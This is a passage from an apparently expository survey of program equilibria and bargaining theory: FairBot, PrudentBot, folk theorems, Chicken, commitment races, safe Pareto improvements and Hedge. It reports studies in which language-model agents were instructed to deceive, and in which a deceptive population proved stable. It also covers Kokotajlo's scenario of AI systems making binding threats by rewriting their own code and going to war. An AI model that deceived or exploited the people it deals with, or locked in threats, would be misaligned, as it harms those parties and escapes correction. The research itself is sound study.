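FairBot as described may search forever, so a usable version must stop after checking all proofs up to some length. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources, which implies that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The required limit is still unknown, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) lists finding an explicit one for a particular proof system among the field's open problems.

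*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares the limited FairBot, which it calls DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), with its mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). If its proofs are limited to ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short, but with a limit of a billion characters it finds a proof and defects.

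Two CUPODs with high limits defect against each other. Each looks for a proof that the other defects, and Löb's theorem guarantees that there is one, by the same reasoning as for two FairBots with the moves swapped. The CUPODs get 1 each, while two FairBots get 3 each, even though CUPOD cooperates when it finds no proof and FairBot defects.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) answered this for a specific proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC. In this proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects. It gets 5, while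 CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. This holds for any limit the two programs share. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result in the proof-checking language Lean, along with the result that two limited FairBots cooperate.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect the extra 2. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

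- The other program will cooperate with PrudentBot.
- The other program would defect against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, because it cooperates even with DefectBot. FairBot passes both tests, as does another PrudentBot.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot gets** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
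| **FairBot gets** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot gets** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot runs its second test with an extra axiom, which states that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because Peano Arithmetic alone can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that no such proof exists, Peano Arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency, since inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

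Barasz and colleagues proved that a simpler modal agent couldn't get the same results. Modal agents are programs whose moves depend only on what they can prove about how their opponents behave. If a modal agent checks only how its opponent plays against it, it can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, because both provably cooperate with it. PrudentBot can tell them apart because it also checks how they play against DefectBot.

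PrudentBot resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, and it raises the same worry about cheating players who would never cheat anyone. Barasz and colleagues reply that people shouldn't picture CooperateBot as a trusting person. In their example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital but almost certainly won't, so with suitable payoffs she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always "cooperates". Nobody thinks she should infect her friends in return. The example works because the virus's behaviour doesn't depend on what she does and she doesn't care about its welfare. It doesn't answer the worry about a person who cooperates with everyone, but a player who cares only about maximising her own points would exploit that person too.

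### Simulating the opponent

Proofs about a large and messy program may be impossible to find in practice. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to running the other program and found a simple way to stop the regress. His program cooperates outright with some small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move.

Suppose two of these programs meet and e is 5%. The first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on, but each simulation has a 5% chance of cooperating without starting another. A program therefore triggers 19 simulations on average, and the chance that the chain never ends is zero. The last simulation cooperates, and each one above it copies that move, up to the original program. Both programs therefore always cooperate and get 3 each.

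The program loses a little against defectors. Against DefectBot, it cooperates 5% of the time and averages 0.95, while DefectBot averages 1.2. DefectBot's player would still do much better by submitting a program that cooperates. If an opponent cooperates with probability q, Oesterheld's program simulates it and therefore cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)q. With the standard payoffs and e below 1/3, the opponent's average payoff rises with q all the way to 1. The opponent's best reply is then to cooperate every time, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium.

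Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program, each simulation takes the place of an earlier round.

With three players, the simulations may never end. Each program has two others to simulate, so with e at 5% each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to set how many imaginary rounds it looks back. It then passes shortened versions of the sequence to the programs it simulates, so they look back fewer rounds than it does and all the simulations end.

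### No program is best against every opponent

PrudentBot scores at least as well as CliqueBot and FairBot against each opponent in the table above. But no program does at least as well as every other program against every possible opponent, and two simple opponents are enough to show this.

One of the two programs is CooperateBot. The other, J, cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. J can check whether its opponent does so by running the opponent's program with CooperateBot's code as input, assuming that all the programs halt.

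A program can get 5 from either opponent. Against CooperateBot, it only has to defect. Against J, it has to defect and also be a program that cooperates with CooperateBot, because that makes J cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues include J in their collection as TitForTatBot, along with OBot, which exploits it. OBot cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. CooperateBot would, so OBot cooperates with it, and J therefore cooperates with OBot. But OBot defects against J, because J wouldn't cooperate with DefectBot.

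| What the program does against CooperateBot | Payoff from CooperateBot | Best possible payoff from J |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperates | 3 | 5 |

No program can get 5 from both opponents, because it would have to defect against CooperateBot and also cooperate with it. Randomising doesn't help, because a program averages 5 against CooperateBot only if it always defects, and J then always defects against that program.

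A program that is best against CooperateBot therefore scores at least 4 less than OBot against J, and a program that is best against J scores 2 less than the maximum against CooperateBot. Which is better depends on how often a player expects to meet each opponent. If she meets CooperateBot with probability p and otherwise meets J, defecting against CooperateBot earns at most 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p on average, while cooperating with it earns up to 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p. Defecting is better only when p is above 2/3. PrudentBot gets 5 from CooperateBot and 1 from J, while FairBot gets 3 from each, so FairBot is better than PrudentBot if J is the more common opponent.

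Barasz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a shorter argument. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X, so X can't be best against that opponent. A defender of X could call this opponent unfair because it identifies X by its text. J is harder to dismiss, since it treats two programs the same whenever they behave the same. Oesterheld tells Filan that most people who discuss fairness in decision problems agree that outcomes should depend on an agent's behaviour and not on the theory it follows. He doubts that this condition is enough, and the case of J supports his doubt.

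Even among modal agents, which respond only to behaviour, Barasz and colleagues found no program that does best against all the others. They proved that if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot each score 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot scores 3.

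J and TrollBot both base their moves on how a program treats some other opponent. A defender of optimal programs could exclude both by allowing only opponents that respond only to how a program treats them. But Barasz and colleagues describe a family of slow-moving FairBot variants that meet this condition and still pose an obstacle. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slowest members of this family, because it has limited power to predict them.

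Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet TrollBot outside a thought experiment, and they think PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one should expect. This is reasonable, but it means recommending PrudentBot based on a guess about who else is playing. They leave open whether a weaker standard of optimality could avoid such guesses.

### The folk theorem: many divisions are equilibria

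Program games also have too many equilibria. Tennenholtz showed that in any game, players can reach any combination of average payoffs in a program equilibrium if the combination meets two conditions. First, the players must be able to produce it by choosing their moves independently, at random if necessary. Second, it must give each player at least the amount the others can't stop him from getting, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Results like this are called folk theorems, after similar results for repeated games that economists knew long before anyone published a proof.

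The proof extends the idea behind CliqueBot. All players submit the same text, which assigns a part to each of them and a punishment for anyone whose program differs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the text could be:

- If the two programs differ, defect.
- If they are identical and this program plays for Row, cooperate.
- If they are identical and this program plays for Column, cooperate half the time and defect half the time.

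Row gets 1.5 on average and Column gets 4. Row can't do better by submitting a different program, because Column's program would then defect and she would get at most 1. If Column's program cooperated only a third of the time, Row would average exactly 1 and Column about 4.33, and this would still be an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which each player gets 3. Mutual defection is another, since no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot.

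Reading source code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. One player may want 3 each while the other wants 4 for himself, and each may submit a program that would be in equilibrium with a copy of itself. Because the two texts differ, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Transparency alone doesn't solve the bargaining problem of choosing among equilibria.

FairBot and simulation-based programs avoid some of this trouble because they don't require identical texts, but they too can support many outcomes. Cooper and colleagues proved a similar folk theorem for their simulation-based programs when the programs share random numbers. It requires only that each player gets strictly more than the others can limit them to. Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

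### Which programs survive

One way to choose among equilibria is to let successful programs spread. Duclaux and colleagues calculated how eight programs fare against each other, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, J, OBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. Their dilemma pays 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. The equilibria fall into three groups:

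| Equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 100% | 2 |
| A mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and a third program | 11 in 18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 0% | 0 |

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. Every population that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation. DUPOC was sometimes the only survivor, but more often it shared the population with CooperateBot and J. DUPOC appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, with a probability of at least one in nine. The result held up fairly well under other assumptions. In a larger collection of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Two of the original pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. When the researchers assumed the opposite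 answer, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

This is encouraging for conditional cooperators. When strangers are paired at random, by contrast, maximisers always do better than cooperators. But the collection contained no program that demands an unequal division, so the simulations can't show which of the many divisions allowed by the folk theorem would win.

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that can see only part of each other's code. They proved that if players don't choose their programs at random, and can always change what their program does without the other program detecting it, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

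In simulations between these extremes, cooperation appeared suddenly. In one series, programs cooperated only if they assigned at least an 80% probability to facing an opponent they would cooperate with under full transparency. When the available information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required a probability of 100% cooperated only when they could identify their opponents exactly.

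### Programs and strategies for language models

For a long time, people struggled to write programs that could understand an unfamiliar opponent. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played randomly. Language models offer another approach, because they can read code and judge it without a proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program.

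Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

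They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other with the standard payoffs. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, cooperative agents to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents to use deception where it helped. After each ten-round match, the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. All three types generally scored highest against the cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited only moderately. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which higher-earning types spread, a cooperative population was stable, but so was a deceptive one.

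These results are only weak evidence about the one-shot game. The programs met for ten rounds at a time, so they could cooperate by responding to past moves, and they increasingly did so. They used their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, and they became simpler, settling on variants of tit for tat.

In Glass's tournament, the nine strategies are short documents in ordinary English instead of code. One player either shares 60 units equally or takes them all. A language model makes that choice by reading both documents and applying the divider's. Each pair of strategies plays twice, so each divides once. Glass assumes that each additional unit is worth less to a player than the last. Under his formula, the two turns together form a prisoner's dilemma. A player scores about 7.5 for taking from a sharer, 6.9 if both share, 4.1 if both take, and 3.4 for sharing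 with a taker.

The winner, Mirror, shares with exactly the strategies that would share with it, much like FairBot. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last, because only the unconditional sharer gave it anything. Glass wrote the nine strategies himself, and the language model was meant to apply each one as written, so a strategy written to share couldn't take instead. Mirror's success therefore depends on both the opponents it faced and a referee that enforces what players write.

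Chivalry, which came third, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. This is J's rule written in prose. A strategy that takes from unconditional sharers gains a little from each of them but loses much more whenever Chivalry refuses to share with it. By Glass's figures, exploiting unconditional sharers is worthwhile only if there are more than about five of them for every player like Chivalry.

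## Chicken and bargaining: two players who both follow the winning rule

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma partly because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But in Chicken, each player most wants the other to give way, and a rule that wins against many opponents is disastrous when both players follow it.

Two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road. Each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

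| | Other dares | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Neither move dominates, because daring yields 2 more than swerving against a driver who swerves but 10 less against a driver who dares. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver dares and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which she dares. In the third, each dares with probability 1/6. Both moves then have an average payoff of 2.67, so neither driver can gain by changing her probability of daring, and they crash in an average of one game in 36.

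### Committing first

Suppose one driver pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where the other driver can see, so she can no longer swerve. If he is a maximiser, he swerves, because that gets him 1 rather than −9, and she gets 5. Throwing out the wheel is rational under causal decision theory (CDT), because it causes him to swerve.

"Commit to daring before the other driver does" is therefore a winning rule against anyone who responds to what he sees. But if both drivers follow it and throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they get −9 each. They would have got 3 each if both had swerved.

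In a large population, the rule's success depends on how many people follow it. Suppose a share x of drivers always commit, and the rest always swerve. With random pairing, they average:

Committed driver: 5 − 14x

Uncommitted driver: 3 − 2x

| Share of committed drivers | Committed driver's average | Uncommitted driver's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 (for a lone committed driver) | 3 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 2.8 |
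| 16.7% | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 50% | −2 | 2 |
| 100% | −9 | 1 (for a lone uncommitted driver) |

When strangers play the prisoner's dilemma, each does better by defecting, no matter how many others defect. But in Chicken, a driver does better by committing only while fewer than one in six drivers commit.

Exact copies can avoid the crash. If both dare with probability q, independently of each other, each gets an average payoff of 3 − 12q², which is highest when neither ever dares. Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore recommends swerving against a copy. Two drivers who reason differently can't rely on this argument.

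### Schelling on binding oneself

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather lose the house. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it.

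The seller can counter by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party has reason to agree, because he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer's commitment therefore works only if the seller can't easily reach the third party.

Schelling also imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first offer with these words wins. But if people bargain by letter, and an offer binds its sender on signing, both may sign before receiving the other's letter. If the buyer has bound himself to pay no more than $16,000 and the seller to take no less than $19,000, they lose a sale that both wanted. A person known to be out of reach has an advantage, since the other side can't deter her from signing by sending a letter first.

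Schelling had the idea of commitment as a graduate student. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls seeing it at work continually over the next five years, when he worked on foreign aid and military negotiations.

### Being known to take revenge

A reputation for revenge can work like a missing steering wheel. Suppose a thief can take something worth 2 from a woman he will never meet again. If she took revenge, he would lose 5 and she would lose a further 1, without recovering what he took. A maximiser in her position wouldn't retaliate, so a thief who knows this robs her and she loses 2.

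If the thief thinks the woman will retaliate with probability v, he expects to gain 2 − 5v by stealing, so he leaves her alone if v is above 40%. A woman known for her temper therefore loses nothing, even though taking revenge after a theft would always leave her worse off. If the thief doesn't know about her temper and steals from her, she retaliates and loses 3, instead of the 2 she would have lost by letting it go.

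Some agents get this advantage without a temper. Schelling notes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A suit may cost the company more than it brings in, but the company can recover the loss in future settlements.

Two vengeful people can live in peace only while they agree about what counts as an injury. Suppose a man takes back a tool that he and his neighbour each believe they own. She retaliates for what she sees as a theft, and he retaliates for what he sees as an unprovoked attack. Their vengefulness, which deters thieves, then harms both of them more than losing the tool would have.

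### Whether irrational agents win

The house buyer is rational. He makes the bet because it serves his ends, and after making it he correctly prefers to walk away from a higher price. His success shows that a maximiser can benefit from having fewer options or different incentives.

Another of Schelling's characters, a man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10, is a less clear case. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. If he is acting, he may be a skilled maximiser. If he really would stab himself over $10, his irrationality benefits him whenever the householder pays, but a comparison with a maximiser also has to count the times he is refused and stabs himself.

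In the discussion of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, one reader observed that a rock on the accelerator beats any intelligent opponent at Chicken. Another objected that a rock has no preferences and so can't win anything. A third replaced the rock with a human driver who has poor judgement or slow reactions. This driver has preferences, and he gets what he wants when a maximiser sees that he won't swerve.

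Irrational agents can therefore beat maximisers in Chicken. But the driver with slow reactions wins only because his opponent knows he won't swerve, and a maximiser who can throw out her steering wheel gets the same payoff of 5. She can also keep the wheel if she sees that the other driver has already thrown out his. Only a maximiser who can't bind herself suffers, like the hitchhiker who can't make herself pay the driver.

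### The demand game against a predictor

In some games, a player can gain the advantage of moving first without binding herself to anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes one such game, which it credits to Vladimir Slepnev. Players A and B each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars she wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. Any pair of numbers that adds up to exactly 10 is an equilibrium, so the players could settle on 5 each or on 9 and 1.

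Now suppose B can predict A perfectly, and A knows it. A reasons as follows:

1. Whatever I write, B will foresee it.
2. If I write 9, B can get $1 by writing 1, and nothing by writing more.
3. B wants money, so B will write 1.
4. I should therefore write 9.

A gets $9 and B gets $1. A could also write 10, but B would then get nothing whatever he wrote, so he would have no reason to leave room for A's demand.

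B would have done better if he were known to be a poor predictor. If the players would otherwise have split the money equally, his ability to predict A costs him $4. A can gain by writing 9 even if B's predictions are imperfect. Suppose B predicts A correctly with probability p and writes 5 whenever he is wrong. A then averages 9p by writing 9 and gets 5 by writing 5, so writing 9 pays more once p is above 5/9, or about 56%.

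Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that greater predictive power can harm an agent. Their B follows updateless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, so the example also counts against the idea that such theories always succeed. A reader of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* found the result less surprising, because the same thing happens if A shows B her number and leaves the room before he writes his. On this view, B's foresight harms him by letting A move first, though he still has to decide what to write.

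### Refusing to give way

B could write 5 whatever he predicts A will write. If A knows this, she writes 5, because that gets her $5 and writing 9 gets her nothing. B's policy raises his payoff from $1 to $5.

FDT recommends the same policy against a blackmailer who can predict his victims, as do Soares and Fallenstein. But refusal works only if the other side responds to it. If A has already settled on 9 without considering B's policy, his refusal costs him $1 and her $9. She may also have a policy of writing 9 whatever she learns about B, reasoning that people who give in to stubborn opponents get exploited. Each policy would do well against a player who gives way, but together the two demands add up to 14, so both players get nothing.

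B could sometimes accept unfair demands instead of always refusing them. Suppose he regards an equal split as fair. When he foresees that A will demand more than $5, he leaves room for her demand rarely enough that her average payoff is no more than $5.

| A's demand | Chance that B accepts (at most) | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| 6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| 7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
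| 8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| 9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

A gains nothing by being greedy, and a small disagreement about fairness does limited damage. If A sincerely believes she deserves 6, they still reach a deal about five times in six. But when A won't change her demand, B does worse than he would by giving way. He also has no guarantee that she will adapt to his policy, since his policy is designed not to adapt to hers. She could just as well punish him for insisting on an equal split, so that he would do better to accept her idea of fairness.

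### The commitment race

If the first commitment wins, each player has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, says this leads consequentialists to threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and to give in to credible threats themselves. By consequentialists he means agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care, for instance, whether someone created their situation by bullying them.

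Being first here depends more on what an agent knows when it commits than on when it commits. Once a consequentialist learns that another agent has committed, it adapts to the commitment. To avoid this, it can commit before finding out, or even before thinking hard about what the other agent is likely to do. The agents would benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each may benefit individually from committing while it still knows very little.

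Two drivers can crash even if both calculate correctly. Suppose each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has committed to daring, and otherwise expects the other to swerve. Committing then has an expected payoff of 3.6, and swerving has one of 2.8. Both therefore commit, and each gets −9. Each made the better choice given her beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong because the other driver was reasoning in the same way.

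Commitments meant only for self-defence can clash too. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but define bullying by different standards of fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the systems meet years later, they end up at war.

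These standards can recommend different divisions. Suppose two people can divide $10, but a legal limit prevents the second from receiving more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could have gained, $10 for the first and $5 for the second, so it gives them $6.67 and $3.33. If each insists on the standard that favours her, their demands add up to $11.67 and they reach no deal, although neither thinks she is asking for more than her share.

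Kokotajlo considers the objection that capable agents wouldn't make such foolish commitments. He replies that the pressure to commit early may lead them to act before they are wise enough to see the danger. He also considers the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, and replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, while an AI system could do it by changing its own code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't make the threat binding. He says he isn't certain the problem is big.

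Refusing to look at the other side doesn't solve the problem, because two drivers who both refuse are back in the original game, where each may still dare. As first published, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. A later note concedes a potentially fatal flaw and claims only that the proposal could stop a slight overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

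### Coins and waiting periods

The drivers could toss a coin to decide who dares. Each would average 3 and they would never crash. Once the coin has landed, neither gains by disobeying it if she expects the other to obey. They both need to see the same coin and trust it.

The drivers also need similar expectations about what would happen without the coin. A driver who thinks the other has less than a 1/7 chance of daring expects a payoff of more than 3 from daring, so she has no reason to agree to the coin. If both are this confident, both refuse the coin and crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that players may pretend to be confident to get better terms.

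Another option is a waiting period during which commitments aren't binding. At the end, each side confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that decision depend on the other's. This gives two drivers who have both thrown out their steering wheels a chance to put them back. But both must accept the same procedure before they make any binding commitments, and they may then race to confirm first.

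### Agreements that leave nobody worse off

A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that leaves no player worse off than she would have been without it, and can leave at least one better off, no matter how the original game would have gone. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. Such an agreement avoids the difficulty with the coin because the players don't have to agree about what would otherwise happen.

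*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies three kinds of promise that could produce such improvements. The other player can check each kind by watching the game. Players can promise not to use certain moves. If they can credibly reveal how they would have played, they can promise to act on that information. Or they can promise to let announced moves determine their real ones, then play a token game in which they only make announcements.

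The 2026 paper works through a token game for a version of Chicken in which player 2 has a third move, conceding. If player 2 concedes, player 1 gets 8 and player 2 gets nothing, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 would never normally concede, because swerving always gives him a higher payoff. But the combined payoff is 8 if he concedes and at most 6 otherwise, and the players can share the extra 2 if they can pay each other.

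The two players agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that the papers will determine what they do.

| What they write | Payoffs without the agreement | What they do under the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 "dare", player 2 "swerve" | 5, 1 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 3 | 5, 3 |
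| Player 1 "swerve", player 2 "dare" | 1, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays him 4 | 4, 4 |

The agreement turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, which is higher than v unless v is already 5. Writing "dare" now gains 1 instead of 2 against a player who writes "swerve", and loses 5 instead of 10 against one who writes "dare". Because both figures have halved, the equilibria do not change, including the one in which each player dares with probability 1/6. Two players who are each sure of winning can therefore both accept the agreement, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

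Both players must believe that they will write down the moves they would really have made. A player who thinks that the milder penalty of −2 will make her opponent bolder could reasonably refuse. The players must also be able to make binding promises, including the promise to crash five times in twelve if both write "dare".

In ordinary Chicken, without the extra move, payments between the players aren't enough, because every outcome except a crash already has a combined payoff of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add an outside bettor. If both drivers write "dare", they swerve instead and pay the bettor 12 each, which leaves each of them at −9, the same as in a crash. Otherwise he gets nothing. If he expects each driver to dare with probability 1/6, he has a 1/36 chance of collecting 24, so the contract is worth 2/3 to him. The drivers sell it to him at that price before they play and keep 1/3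 each, which raises their average from 2.67 to 3.

Here the drivers must agree not to make any other commitments before the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by committing to dare. The bettor must not influence how they play. The drivers must also not learn anything about each other from the price, so someone else may have to hold the money until the game is over.

Players who submit programs can also fail to settle on one equilibrium. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), which studies such failures, cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin that, with negotiation before a game, players in bargaining problems are guaranteed a certain minimum payoff only when they know each other's strategies exactly.

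Players can also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the game with the conceding move, they could use a token game that adds 2 to player 1's payoff in every outcome and nothing to player 2's, or one that does the reverse. Neither makes anyone worse off, but each player prefers the one that raises their own payoff. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on one. If the players can't agree, they return to the original game of Chicken, with the same chance of a crash as before.

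## Matching pennies: what a procedure can guarantee against any opponent

Unlike two drivers playing Chicken, who both want to avoid a crash, the players in matching pennies have no shared interest. Each turns a penny to heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. The matcher wins $1 from the mismatcher if the pennies show the same side and pays the mismatcher $1 if they differ.

| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
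|---|---|---|
| **Matcher plays heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Matcher plays tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so two people who follow the same procedure can't both win. If the procedure ignores its user's role and always returns the same move in the same circumstances, the matcher wins every time. A procedure that takes the role into account can only change which of its users loses. Letting the players read each other's source code doesn't change this, because no outcome is better for both of them than another.

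A procedure can still promise its user something more modest, which is a minimum that no opponent can take away.

### Tossing a coin

Suppose the matcher plays heads with probability p. She averages 2p − 1 if the mismatcher plays heads and 1 − 2p if he plays tails. An opponent who knows whether p is above or below 1/2 can make her lose on average by playing tails if it is above and heads if it is below. If p is exactly 1/2, she averages zero whatever he does.

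Game theorists call the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee her security level. In matching pennies it is zero for both players. The matcher can reach it by flipping a fair coin, without knowing anything about her opponent. He gains nothing from knowing her whole procedure unless he can foresee how the coin will land, in which case he can beat her every time.

The right probabilities depend on the payoffs. If the mismatcher pays the matcher $3 instead of $1 when both play heads, she should play heads only a third of the time. She then averages 33 cents a round whichever side he plays. He can keep her average from going any higher by also playing heads a third of the time.

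John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two figures always agree. In any two-player game with finitely many moves where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is a number v such that the first player can guarantee herself an average of at least v, and the second can keep her average to no more than v. This result, the minimax theorem, provides the kind of guarantee people hope for from rationality, because it holds however clever the opponent is.

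In other games, aiming only for the security level can be much too cautious. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players who settle for their security level get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

### Learning from an opponent's mistakes

A matcher who always tosses a coin expects to break even against any opponent, even one who plays heads every time. Over 10,000 rounds, she could have won $10,000 from him by playing heads every time herself. A better procedure would detect the pattern and exploit it, without leaving her vulnerable to an opponent who sets a pattern as a trap.

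The statistician James Hannan showed in 1957 that such procedures exist. They earn on average nearly as much as the best single fixed move would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made. The shortfall is the procedure's regret:

Regret = total payoff of the best fixed move against the opponent's actual moves − total payoff of the procedure

A procedure is Hannan consistent, or universally consistent, if its regret per round shrinks towards zero against every opponent.

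One such procedure is the multiplicative-weights rule, also called Hedge. It uses losses between 0 and 1, so in matching pennies a win counts as 0 and a defeat as 1.

1. Give each of the N available moves a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose a move at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. After the round, work out the loss that each move would have brought, and multiply its weight by e^(−η × loss).
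4. Repeat from step 2.

The number η sets how quickly the rule learns. As *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) recounts, Freund and Schapire showed that if η is √(8 ln N / T), the regret over T rounds is at most

√((T/2) ln N)

With 2 moves and 10,000 rounds, this is √(5,000 × 0.693), or about 59 units. A unit is the difference between winning and losing a round, here $2, so the regret is at most $118, or just over a cent a round.

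For this game η is about 0.0235, so a move's weight falls by 2.3% for each round in which it would have lost. If the mismatcher plays heads in 60 of the first 100 rounds, the matcher then plays heads with probability 62%. That probability is 99% if he plays heads in 600 of the first 1,000 rounds.

The proof tracks the sum of the weights. Let L be the procedure's total expected loss and L* the total loss of the best fixed move.

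1. The total starts at N. At the end, it is at least as large as the best move's own weight, e^(−ηL*).
2. In a round where the procedure expects to lose l, the total shrinks to at most e^(−ηl + η²/8) times its previous size. This follows from a standard inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding.
3. After T rounds, the total is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + Tη²/8).
4. Putting steps 1 and 3 together gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

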